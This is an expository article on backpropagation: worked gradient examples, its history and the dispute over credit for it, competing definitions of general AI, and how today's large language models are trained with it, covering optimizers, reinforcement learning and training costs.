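# Backpropagation and the Argument over Whether It Leads to General AI

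## How backpropagation works and where it came from

Backpropagation is the central algorithm for training artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all large AI models. It addresses the credit assignment problem, which is how to find which of a network's many internal connections caused an error or a success. A large network has billions of connections, and a wrong output does not by itself show which of them caused the error or which way each should change. Backpropagation works this out for every connection in one sweep, with little enough computation to make very large networks practical. Its success has contributed to a long-running argument over whether the same method, on a larger scale, will produce general AI, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some researchers expect that it will, while others think some further idea is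 missing.

### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training changes. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

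Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For any given example, the loss depends on every weight. Its partial derivative with respect to one weight is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly while the others stayed the same. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives, one for each weight. A positive entry means that raising the weight slightly would increase the loss, and a large entry means that the loss is sensitive to that weight.

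Gradient descent is the rule that puts the list to use. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient entry

The people running the training choose the learning rate, a small positive number. Backpropagation computes the gradient that gradient descent uses.

### An example with two weights

A network with two weights in a row is enough to show the whole procedure. The input is x = 2. The first weight, w₁ = 0.5, multiplies the input, and the result goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The second weight, w₂ = 3, multiplies the ReLU's output to give the network's output. The target is 1, and the loss E is half the squared difference between output and target.

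The forward pass runs from input to loss:

- input to the hidden unit: z = w₁ × x = 0.5 × 2 = 1
- output of the hidden unit: h = ReLU(1) = 1
- output of the network: y = w₂ × h = 3 × 1 = 3
- loss: E = ½ × (3 − 1)² = 2

The backward pass starts at the loss and retraces these steps, asking at each one how strongly the loss depends on the quantity just reached:

- for the output: ∂E/∂y = 3 − 1 = 2
- for the second weight: ∂E/∂w₂ = 2 × h = 2 × 1 = 2
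- for the hidden unit's output: ∂E/∂h = 2 × w₂ = 2 × 3 = 6
- for the hidden unit's input: ∂E/∂z = 6 × 1 = 6, because the slope of ReLU is 1 for positive numbers
- for the first weight: ∂E/∂w₁ = 6 × x = 6 × 2 = 12

The gradient is therefore 12 for the first weight and 2 for the second. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 moves the output to 3.006 and the loss to about 2.012. The loss rises by about 0.012, which is 12 times the change in the weight, as the gradient predicts. The first weight affects the loss more, although it is farther from the output, because any change to it is multiplied by the input of 2 and the second weight of 3.

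With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent lowers w₁ by 0.12, to 0.38, and w₂ by 0.02, to 2.98. A new forward pass gives an output of about 2.26 and a loss of about 0.80, down from 2.

The loss would have dropped further, to 0.52, if the slopes had stayed constant along the way. But a gradient describes the loss only at the point where it is computed, so training takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With the same gradient, a learning rate of 0.1 would have made the step too large. The first weight would have become −0.7, and the hidden unit would have received −1.4 and output zero. The loss would have been 0.5, which is lower than the 0.80 reached with the smaller step. But the slope of ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so both gradient entries would now be zero and further steps on this example would not change the weights.

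### The chain rule through many layers

The multiplications in the backward pass are applications of the chain rule. If a affects b and b affects c, then the rate at which c changes with a is the product of the two separate rates. Take a network of four layers with one unit in each. Layer k computes zₖ = wₖ × hₖ₋₁ and then hₖ = f(zₖ), where h₀ is the input, f is the unit's function and f′ is its slope. Let δₖ (delta) stand for ∂E/∂zₖ, the sensitivity of the loss to the input of layer k. Then:

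- δ₄ = ∂E/∂h₄ × f′(z₄)
- δ₃ = δ₄ × w₄ × f′(z₃)
- δ₂ = δ₃ × w₃ × f′(z₂)
- δ₁ = δ₂ × w₂ × f′(z₁)
- for every layer, ∂E/∂wₖ = δₖ × hₖ₋₁

Written out in full, the gradient entry for the first weight is a product of nine factors, and most of them appear again in the entries for the later weights. Computing each entry from scratch would repeat the same multiplications. Going backward avoids this because each δ already includes the multiplications done for the layers above it.

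In a real network each layer has many units, and a hidden unit affects the loss through every unit that it feeds. The separate influences add up. For a unit j, which receives input from units i and feeds units k, the general rule is:

- δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σₖ (wⱼₖ × δₖ)
- ∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = δⱼ × hᵢ

These two lines, which the computer applies layer by layer from the top down, are the whole of backpropagation for a layered network.

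Most of the saving comes from the sum in the first line. Another way to get the gradient is to trace every path from a weight to the loss, multiply the rates along each path and add the products. The effort this takes typically grows exponentially with the depth of the computation. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, the mathematician Andreas Griewank (2012) gives a tiny example with two inputs and three computed values, where tracing paths takes seven multiplications and the backward sweep takes four. In a stack of ten fully connected layers of 100 units, a single unit in the first layer reaches the top layer by 10¹⁸ paths. The backward sweep covers all the paths from every unit in the first layer by using each of the 90,000 connections between the layers once.

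### The cost of a gradient

The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to run the network once, then run it again for each weight with only that weight changed slightly, and record how much the loss changes. For n weights this takes n + 1 forward passes, and the result is only approximate because each change has a finite size.

For a long time many people assumed that any gradient must take about that much computation. Griewank quotes the optimization researcher Phil Wolfe, who in 1982 called this a common misconception and said that computing a function with its gradient usually takes 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. Griewank's own analysis gives a ratio of exactly three, regardless of the number of variables, for calculations built from additions and multiplications when only the multiplications are counted.

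Backpropagation computes a neural network's gradient with about as much computation as three forward passes, whatever the size of the network. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication, with the signal from the layer below. The backward pass takes two multiplications per weight. One multiplies the weight by the error term δ from the layer above, to carry the error further down, and the other multiplies the same δ by the stored signal, to give the weight's entry in the gradient. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For a network with a billion weights, finding the gradient by trial, changing one weight at a time, would take a billion and one forward passes for every update.

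Backpropagation's efficiency depends on the loss being a single number. One backward sweep computes the effect of every weight on that number. Software can also apply the chain rule forward, carrying derivatives along from the inputs, but each forward sweep gives the effect of only one weight. When a calculation has several results and each needs its own gradient, the computation required by the backward method grows in proportion to the number of results, and Griewank shows that in general no other method can avoid this growth.

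Backpropagation also needs memory to store values from the forward pass. The backward pass in the two-weight example used x and h, and a large network has to keep many such values until the backward pass reaches them. In the simplest scheme, storage grows with the number of operations in the forward pass. Checkpointing stores only some of the values and recomputes the rest when they are needed, which can cut memory use by orders of magnitude but requires extra computation.

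### Discovery and rediscovery

Researchers wanted such an algorithm well before they had one. In 1962 Frank Rosenblatt, who developed early neural networks called perceptrons, wrote of a "back-propagating error-correction procedure". As Liu recounts in *backstory of backpropagation*, it had little in common with the present algorithm. Rosenblatt's units output either 0 or 1, and a function that jumps between two values has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so the chain rule gives no useful error signal for earlier layers. Rosenblatt instead used rules of thumb to create error signals for the hidden units, and usually wired the first layer at random and trained only the second. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff did use gradient descent in the early 1960s, but on a single layer. They spent years looking for a way to train two layers together and never found it, because their units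 had the same sharp threshold. Liu is puzzled that nobody in this first generation switched to smooth units. Apart from bad luck, Liu's leading guess is that they were following the biology of the time, which held that neurons either fire or do not.

Control engineers, meanwhile, had developed a similar method to work out how a small change in the controls at one moment, such as the pressure on a car's pedal, would alter the total cost of a journey. Their equations ran backward in time from the end of the journey. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* credits Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson with this continuous form of backpropagation in the early 1960s, and Stuart Dreyfus with a 1962 derivation that used only the chain rule.

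The efficient version for ordinary step-by-step computation appeared in the 1970 master's thesis of Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki. Computers of the day rounded every intermediate result, and Linnainmaa was studying how much each small error would shift the final answer. Backpropagation does the same calculation for small changes in a network's weights. Linnainmaa told Griewank that the idea came on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. The technique is now called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and it works for any program made of differentiable steps. The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) treats backpropagation as essentially this technique applied to a network and its loss. Linnainmaa did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and published some of the results in English only in 1976. Griewank, who rediscovered the technique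 in 1987, lists chemical engineers, circuit designers, weather forecasters and computer scientists among the others who found it independently.

Paul Werbos brought the method to neural networks. According to Liu, he worked it out in 1971 but was repeatedly refused when he tried to publish it. His 1974 doctoral thesis discusses neural networks, though the online post *Who invented backpropagation?* describes that discussion as preliminary. His 1982 paper applied the method fully to networks.

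That same year, the psychologist David Rumelhart independently rediscovered the algorithm. He started from Widrow and Hoff's rule for a single layer and tried to extend it to several. His colleagues were unenthusiastic. Geoffrey Hinton, who later became the method's best-known champion, first told Rumelhart that it could not work because units that started out identical would stay identical. Random starting weights solve that problem. Hinton then objected that training would get stuck, and turned to a different kind of network, the Boltzmann machine. Terrence Sejnowski, his collaborator on that project, tried backpropagation and found it about ten times faster. Hinton returned to backpropagation after more than a year of trouble with Boltzmann machines.

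### What the 1986 paper added

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, made the method famous. It focused mainly on what hidden units learn. A task specifies the desired state of the output units but not of the hidden units, so a learning procedure has to determine when each hidden unit should be active, which amounts to determining what the unit represents. In perceptrons, a person fixed the connections into the intermediate units by hand.

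In the first experiment, a network had to report whether the right half of a row of six binary digits mirrored the left. No single digit carries any evidence of symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot do the task. After 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows, a network with only two hidden units had learned to do it. Its weights for mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row cancelled itself out and left both hidden units off. Within each half, the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-rows a different total, so no asymmetrical row could cancel out.

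The second experiment used two family trees of the same shape, one of 12 English people and the other of 12 Italians. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to switch on the units for the right people, here Colin's two aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, and nothing in the input marked anyone's nationality, age or place in the tree. Yet the six hidden units that received the names came to encode such facts. One separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and another the branch of the family. Because most of the units ignored nationality, the network represented each English person much like their Italian counterpart, and could apply what it had learned from one tree to the other. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 facts in the two trees, and it got the remaining four right.

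Four facts are a very small test of generalization, which is performance on cases outside the training data, and the matching family trees made this kind of transfer easier. The learned features are the stronger result. The network came to represent generations and family branches without being given either concept, because doing so lowered the loss. The paper also states that the procedure, in its form at the time, was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

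### The dispute over credit

Hinton won the Honda Prize in 2019, and the announcement credited him with inventing backpropagation. The following April, Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, published an objection that listed six attributions of credit as false or misleading and complained that Hinton's best-known papers had left out essential earlier work. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports the exchange. Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation", and said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had. He said the 1986 paper did not cite those people because he and his co-authors did not know of them. Hinton did claim credit for showing clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which he said had made it popular.

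The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about which contribution counts as the invention. Liu distinguishes priority, which means having the idea first, from paternity, which means that later work descends from one's own. By these definitions, Linnainmaa has only priority, since hardly anyone cited his thesis before the 2010s. Rumelhart has only paternity, and Werbos has both. The scheme is useful, but it gives no weight to the control engineers, whose equations, in Liu's view, lead almost inevitably to the same algorithm.

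### Five things that the name often covers

The number of independent discoveries matters to the argument about general AI. Weather forecasters have long used the reverse mode to adjust models of the atmosphere until they match past observations. The same algorithm trains neural networks, but in forecasting it produces a better estimate of the weather. What a system learns to do therefore depends on much more than backpropagation, although the word is sometimes used loosely to include much of the rest. It is useful to distinguish five components.

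| Component | What it settles | In the two-weight example | In the family-tree network of 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient computation | How the loss responds to each weight | The backward pass that gives 12 and 2 | A backward pass through a five-layer network |
| Update rule | How far each weight moves, and which way | Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 | Gradient descent with momentum and weight decay |
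| Architecture | Which units exist, what they compute and how they connect | One ReLU unit between two weights | 36 input units, hidden layers of 12, 12 and 6 units, 24 output units |
| Objective | What counts as an error | Half the squared distance from the target | Squared error, ignoring outputs already close enough to the target |
| Data | Which cases the network meets in training | One input with one target | 100 facts about two families |

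Strictly speaking, backpropagation only computes the gradient. Gradient descent is the separate step that uses the gradient to change the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues kept the two apart. They first derived the gradient, then offered two ways of using it, the plain rule and a faster one with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous change to each new one. They also used weight decay in their family-tree network, shrinking every weight slightly after each change, which made the learned features easier to read. Backpropagation and gradient descent together make up gradient training, which is usually what people mean when they argue over whether one method can lead to general AI.

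Several familiar complaints about backpropagation are really about other parts of training. For example, Hinton worried early on that training would get stuck. Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it can end up in a local minimum, a point from which every small step leads upward although lower ground exists elsewhere. This problem comes from gradient descent and the shape of the loss, so even a perfectly accurate gradient does not cure it. The experiments of 1986 suggested that it rarely matters. Rumelhart and colleagues met seriously bad local minima only in networks that had barely enough connections for the task, and found that adding a few more opened ways around the barriers. This changed the architecture but not how the gradient was computed.

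Backpropagation can work without a teacher who supplies the right answers, though another complaint is that it needs one. It requires a loss whose slope it can compute, and the objective and data determine that loss. For instance, a large language model is trained to predict the next token, so its targets come from the text itself.

Claims in the method's favour need the same care. When a network trained with backpropagation does something impressive, the architecture, objective and data contributed along with the gradient computation. A forecast that gradient training will reach general AI is in effect a forecast about all of these together, including objectives and data that nobody has tried yet.

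### What general AI means

There is no agreed definition of general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the competing definitions differ in how much they require. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, uses a demanding one. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and does not accept strong scores on narrow tests as a substitute. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Very few humans could pass this test, which requires a result that is among the highest achievements of human thought and is absent from the training data.

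Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind and an early user of the term AGI, prefers a scale. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes its stages. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg proposes a two-part test for minimal AGI. The system must pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and teams of people with full access to its workings must then search for months without finding a weak point. The second part makes "minimal" a stricter standard than it sounds, because reliably failing a single ordinary task would disqualify a system.

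OpenAI has defined AGI as the ability to do most cognitive work that has economic value. The choice of definition has practical consequences, as a disagreement in September 2026 showed. After OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman declared that the age of AGI had begun, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, agreed. Legg disagreed, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times. He found the model's abilities impressive in places but thought they fell short even of OpenAI's own definition.

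These definitions all require a range of abilities roughly as wide as a human being's. They differ on whether the standard is a typical person, the best that people have ever done, or the bulk of paid mental work. Someone could consistently believe that gradient training will reach Legg's minimal AGI and doubt that it could ever pass Hassabis's Einstein Test.

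## How today's large models are trained with it

The networks of 1986 had only a few layers, and for about two decades adding more usually made training worse. Current language models have dozens of layers, but their gradients are still computed by backpropagation. The main changes were in network design and hardware.

### Gradients that shrink or explode

Because of the chain rule, the backward pass multiplies the error term δ at each layer by a weight and by the slope of the unit's activation function. If the combined factor is usually below 1, the gradient shrinks exponentially with depth, and the early layers hardly learn. A factor of 0.9 per layer, for example, leaves about 0.003% of the signal after 100 layers. If the factor is usually above 1, the gradient grows exponentially, and a single update can ruin the weights. A factor of 1.1 per layer multiplies the signal by almost 14,000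 after 100 layers.

Early networks were especially prone to shrinking gradients because their units used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope never exceeds 0.25. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows this with a stack of 30 sigmoid layers, where the gradient at the first layer is about nineteen orders of magnitude smaller than at the last. The sigmoid's slope alone accounts for at least seventeen of those orders of magnitude.

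By the late 1980s, experiments had shown that deep networks were hard to train. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits the 1991 diploma thesis of his student Sepp Hochreiter with formally identifying vanishing and exploding gradients as a major reason. The problem was worst in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, so processing a long text is like passing it through a very deep network. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a paragraph whose next word, "Serbia", depends on something at the very beginning. Little of the error signal is left by the time it travels back that far.

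### What made deep networks trainable

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed a simple remedy for exploding gradients, called clipping. Whenever the gradient's length exceeds a set limit, clipping scales the whole gradient down without changing its direction.

Fixing shrinking gradients took several changes. One was to replace the sigmoid with the ReLU, whose slope is 1 for any positive input, so active units pass the error back at full strength. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the weights are still in the product and inactive units pass nothing back. *Geometric Deep Learning* therefore goes a little too far in crediting the ReLU with fixing the problem in networks without recurrence. Choosing the random starting weights carefully helps keep the product of weight and slope near 1. Normalization, which rescales the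 signals inside the network to a standard size during the forward pass, helps keep it there as training proceeds.

Graphics processors also mattered because they can do many simple calculations at once. They were designed for video games, but the multiplications in a neural network can be done the same way. Faster hardware allows many more updates on much more data, though it does not make small gradients larger.

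AlexNet brought several of these changes together in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained it on two graphics processors to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, computing its gradients by ordinary backpropagation. The network had eight layers of weights, about 60 million parameters and ReLU units, and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. In that year's ImageNet competition, its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The result persuaded much of the field to switch to deep networks.

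Networks of 100 layers or more became practical in 2015 with residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ)

Here F is the function the layer computes. The derivative of this step is 1 + F′, or the identity matrix plus a matrix of slopes when x is a list of numbers. Multiplying these factors across many layers gives a sum in which one term is a product of only 1s, so small slopes don't shrink it. The error signal therefore has a direct route from the last layer to the first. In the textbook's experiment, the gradient of a 30-layer residual version stays almost the same size across the layers. F′ can be negative and cancel part of the 1, so this isn't guaranteed, but it works well in practice.

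Depth still causes trouble in very large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a wider kind of residual connection that mixes several parallel streams. An earlier form often made training unstable, so the engineers restricted the mixing so that it cannot amplify a signal in the forward or backward pass. They also found two techniques that prevented sudden jumps in the loss, though they did not fully understand why these worked. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that residual connections largely solved the gradient problem, but that the deepest layers of trained models often contribute little while requiring as much computation as the others.

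### One step of pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. At each position, the network produces a list of numbers called the final hidden state, which an output layer turns into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

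Suppose the training text reads "The cat slept on the sofa", and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "mat", "sofa" and "moon". The hidden state after "the" is a single number, h = 1, and the output weights for the three tokens are 1, 0 and −1.

| | mat | sofa | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (weight × h) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exponential of the score | 2.718 | 1 | 0.368 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
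| Gradient of the loss for the score | 0.665 | −0.755 | 0.090 |

The loss is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. That probability is 0.245, so the loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. If the model had assigned the correct token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

The last row of the table follows from writing the loss in terms of the scores z:

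loss = ln(Σ exp(zᵢ)) − z(correct)

The derivative of the first term with respect to any score is that token's probability. The second term subtracts 1 for the correct token only. Each token's entry in the gradient is therefore its predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. The model gave "mat" far too much probability, so "mat" gets a large positive entry. Subtracting each entry from its score would lower the loss and raise the probability of "sofa" from 0.245 to 0.551.

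Training cannot set the scores directly, however. It has to change the weights that produce them, and the backward pass works out how:

- for the three output weights: each entry × h, which gives 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090
- for the hidden state: 1 × 0.665 + 0 × (−0.755) + (−1) × 0.090 = 0.575

The positive result for the hidden state means that a lower h would reduce the loss by making the model less confident in "mat". The error signal of 0.575 then passes back to the layers that computed h. In a real transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the hidden state has thousands of numbers and the signal travels through dozens of layers. The signal also reaches earlier tokens through attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on them, so a wrong guess after "the" changes how the network processes "cat".

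The software does this for every position in a large batch of text, averages the gradients and makes one update. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of its V4 models, on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, which takes at least about 350,000 updates.

### The dispute over the output layer

In the three-token example, the gradient entry largest in magnitude was −0.755, for the correct token, "sofa". It contributed nothing to the error signal for the hidden state because its output weight was zero. Something similar happens in real models, where the hidden state might have 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary 50,000 tokens or more. The output layer compresses a long list of errors into a much shorter one before it reaches the other layers.

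In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured this compression in five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The part of the gradient that the output layer blocks had 95–99% of the full gradient's length. The blocked part and the part that passes are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the part that passes has about 14–31% of the full length, not 1–5%. In the three-token example, the blocked part has 92% of the full length.

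To test whether the output layer slows learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the width of that layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The widest model needed about 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest reached after 11 billion, a sixteenfold difference. They also built an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one symbol. A model learned this language easily when the vocabulary was small but failed when it had 131,072 symbols. They concluded that the output layer makes language models learn less efficiently than they could.

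Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the measurement but disputes the conclusion. Narrowing the output layer also changes which predictions the model can make, so the experiment mixes two effects. Murugan separated them by narrowing only the error signal sent down to the other layers, which left the possible predictions unchanged. Halving the signal's width raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the output layer's width raised it by 0.180. The blocked part of the gradient still trains the output layer, just as −0.755 still changes the weight for "sofa". When Murugan removed that part from the output layer's update, the loss of a small model rose from 2.26 to 2.89. In the artificial language, each sequence was 64 copies of one symbol, so with the largest vocabulary the model saw only about five separate sequences per symbol, which may be why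 it failed.

Murugan's objections to the method are convincing, but the largest model in these experiments had 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of Godey and Artzi's. The output layer does compress the gradient, but nobody has shown how much this harms a large model. Both sides tried to get more of the gradient through, but neither found a method that beat ordinary training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second route around the output layer for both predictions and gradients. Because it changes both, a gain would not by itself show which had been the problem.

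The dispute is more about architecture than backpropagation. The value 0.575 is the exact gradient for the hidden state, but a hidden state with few numbers can change in only a few ways, whatever algorithm trains the network.

### What a training run costs

A simple count gives the cost of training. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, which makes 4 more. Therefore:

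training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Using a finished model takes only the forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter per token.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the available blocks of weights, and only these active parameters count in the estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or roughly 10²⁵ operations. The rule agrees well with published figures. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports about 5 × 10²² operations for its largest run, which trained a model with 8 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens. The rule gives 4.8 × 10²². It leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another in attention, which has no weights of its own and takes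 a lot of computation for long texts.

Storing a large model's activations, the signals from its forward pass, for use in the backward pass takes a lot of memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and a hidden state of 7,168 numbers. Storing one hidden state per layer for each token in a million-token text would take almost 900 gigabytes at two bytes per number, more than a single processor can hold. DeepSeek's engineers therefore use checkpointing, recomputing most of the hidden states between layers but storing results that would take a lot of computation to reproduce. Recomputing everything would require a second forward pass and increase the computation from 6 operations to about 8.

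Stopping the backward pass early can also save training time. Shen and Li (2026), in *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, tried this on small models that run the same layers about 16 times in a row. Sending the error back through only the last four repetitions, instead of the last eight, cut training time by 18%. Using the saved time for extra updates gave a lower loss, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they quadrupled the training budget.

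### From gradient to update

The program that turns a gradient into changes in the weights is called the optimizer. Few large models use plain gradient descent. The standard choice for most of the past decade has been AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradient entries (m) and one of their squares (v):

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε) − learning rate × λ × old weight

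The small number ε prevents division by zero, and the last term is weight decay. Dividing by √v evens out differences in gradient scale, so a weight whose gradient is always 0.001 and one whose gradient is always 10 both move by about one learning rate per step.

AdamW treats each weight separately, although the weights of a layer form a matrix. Two newer optimizers use this structure. In a typical gradient matrix, a few patterns of change are much stronger than the rest. Muon adjusts the matrix so that all the patterns have about equal strength. SOAP rotates the matrix to a set of axes on which its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam's rule there and rotates the result back. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares all three on a model with 760 million parameters:

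| Optimizer | Final loss | Optimizer's memory (AdamW = 1) | Time per update (AdamW = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

The size of the advantage is disputed. Developers of new optimizers have often claimed to train twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many such claims rested on a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast. A well-tuned AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as the best alternatives for models of 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) ranked AdEMAMix and MARS above Muon and SOAP. Wen and colleagues attributed most of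 this disagreement to batch size, because Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with much smaller batches.

Khona and colleagues, at the chip maker NVIDIA, found that the gain persisted in large models, although the trend in these earlier results suggested it might vanish. In models of up to 72 billion parameters, both Muon and SOAP reached a lower loss than AdamW. The difference was clearest with very large batches, which let a company spread a training run over more processors. Scores on ability tests were mixed. On the largest model, Muon raised the average coding score from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the average mathematics score from 84.0 to 80.8.

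Some leading laboratories have switched from AdamW to Muon. DeepSeek used Muon for most of the weights in V4 and kept AdamW for a few parts, such as the output layer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refined version of Muon and reports that it also worked better in two other Chinese models, GLM 5 and Kimi K3. All of these optimizers start from the same gradient, computed by backpropagation.

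### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining works because the text supplies a correct next token, but many tasks have no single correct output. For example, thousands of different programs might pass the same tests. For these tasks, reinforcement learning lets the model produce an answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails.

This seems to leave backpropagation with nothing to work on, because a pass-or-fail test has no useful slope. Policy gradient methods avoid the problem by never differentiating the reward. Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces answer y, and R(y) the reward for it. The expected reward is Σ π(y) × R(y). Only π depends on the weights, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Therefore:

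gradient of expected reward = average over the model's own answers of R(y) × gradient of log π(y)

In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer and a separate program scores it. Backpropagation then computes an ordinary gradient, which measures how each weight affects the log-probability of that answer. Training multiplies this gradient by the score, called the reward. A high reward makes the model more likely to give the same answer in future.

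Developers usually compare several answers to the same question. *RAPID* (Huang, Anupam and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version that replaces the reward with the advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average. If one of four answers succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

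The gradient is computed much as in pretraining, with the token the model chose in place of the correct token. Suppose the model generated "sofa" as part of the successful answer. The gradient for the three scores is then the one from the pretraining example multiplied by 0.75, which gives 0.499, −0.566 and 0.068. In a failed answer, the multiplier would be −0.25, and the update would make "sofa" less likely.

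This method handles only part of the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation computes how each weight influenced the answer, but every token in the answer receives the same advantage, whether it was the crucial step or a mistake that the model later corrected. Training gradually distinguishes the two, but only by averaging over many answers.

DeepSeek used a method of this kind to train separate V4 specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text the single model had generated. This last stage needs no reward but also relies on backpropagation.

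### What backpropagation does not do

When someone uses a finished language model, there is normally no backward pass and the weights stay as they are. Training has shaped everything the model does, but much of what a user sees also depends on other processes:

- Sampling turns probabilities into text. The network gives each possible token a probability, and an ordinary program picks one, often at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and runs the network again.
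- In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the text supplied at the time of use, such as a few worked examples. It takes place in the activations of the forward pass, and the effect is gone once that text is removed.
- Tool use requires outside software. DeepSeek-V4 writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its settings. Another program has to run the tool and put the result into the model's text.
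- Search means generating many candidate answers and keeping the best, for example by running each one through a set of tests. The model proposes the candidates, and the surrounding program decides how many to try and which to keep.
- Architecture is largely a human choice. DeepSeek's engineers gave V4-Pro 61 layers and 384 specialized experts in each, of which six are active for any token. The gradient gives no direct guidance on such numbers, because there is no such thing as a slightly larger number of layers.
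- People also choose the data. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced web pages and sought out long documents such as scientific papers. Backpropagation computes how to fit whatever text it receives, and has no means of finding better text.

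## What it explains about model abilities and what it leaves unexplained

A trained network is good at a task only if three conditions hold: some setting of its weights can do the task, training finds such a setting, and that setting works on new cases as well as on the training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call these the problems of representation, optimization and generalization. Backpropagation helps with optimization because it makes the search for good weights computationally practical. But the architecture, chosen before training, determines what a network can represent, and the gradient is calculated only from errors on the training data.

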